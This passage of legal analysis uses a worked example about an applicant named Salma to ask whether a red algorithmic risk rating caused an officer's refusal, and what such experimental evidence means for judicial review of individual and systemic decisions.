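Suppose Salma applies to Department B, receives a red rating and is refused. Officers there refuse 52 out of 100 files like hers when the rating is red, and would refuse 40 without a rating. If a red rating never turns a refusal into an approval, it caused 12 of the 52 refusals, or 23%. Nobody can tell from the experiment whether Salma's refusal is one of those 12. Officers would probably have refused her without the rating, even though ratings clearly affect decisions in that office. The rating would probably be the cause of her refusal only if it more than doubled the refusal rate.

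That calculation counts only the cases in which the rating changed the outcome. An officer could also have treated the red rating as decisive in a file they would have refused anyway. This would still be fettering, but the test could not detect it.

A judge could still use the result to answer the objection that the tool's influence is speculative in general, but would still have to decide whether it affected this file. If Salma had alleged from the start that the rating swayed the officer, the experiment would support an order to produce the rating and any related records. It could also persuade a judge to expect sworn evidence from the officer instead of relying on the presumption of consideration, particularly if the written reasons repeated the warning and did not address her father's letter.

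The average effect could be central in a challenge to a whole system, such as the one against the UK streaming tool. A result like Department A's would help the government in either kind of case, and would be better evidence of officers' independence than a training manual.
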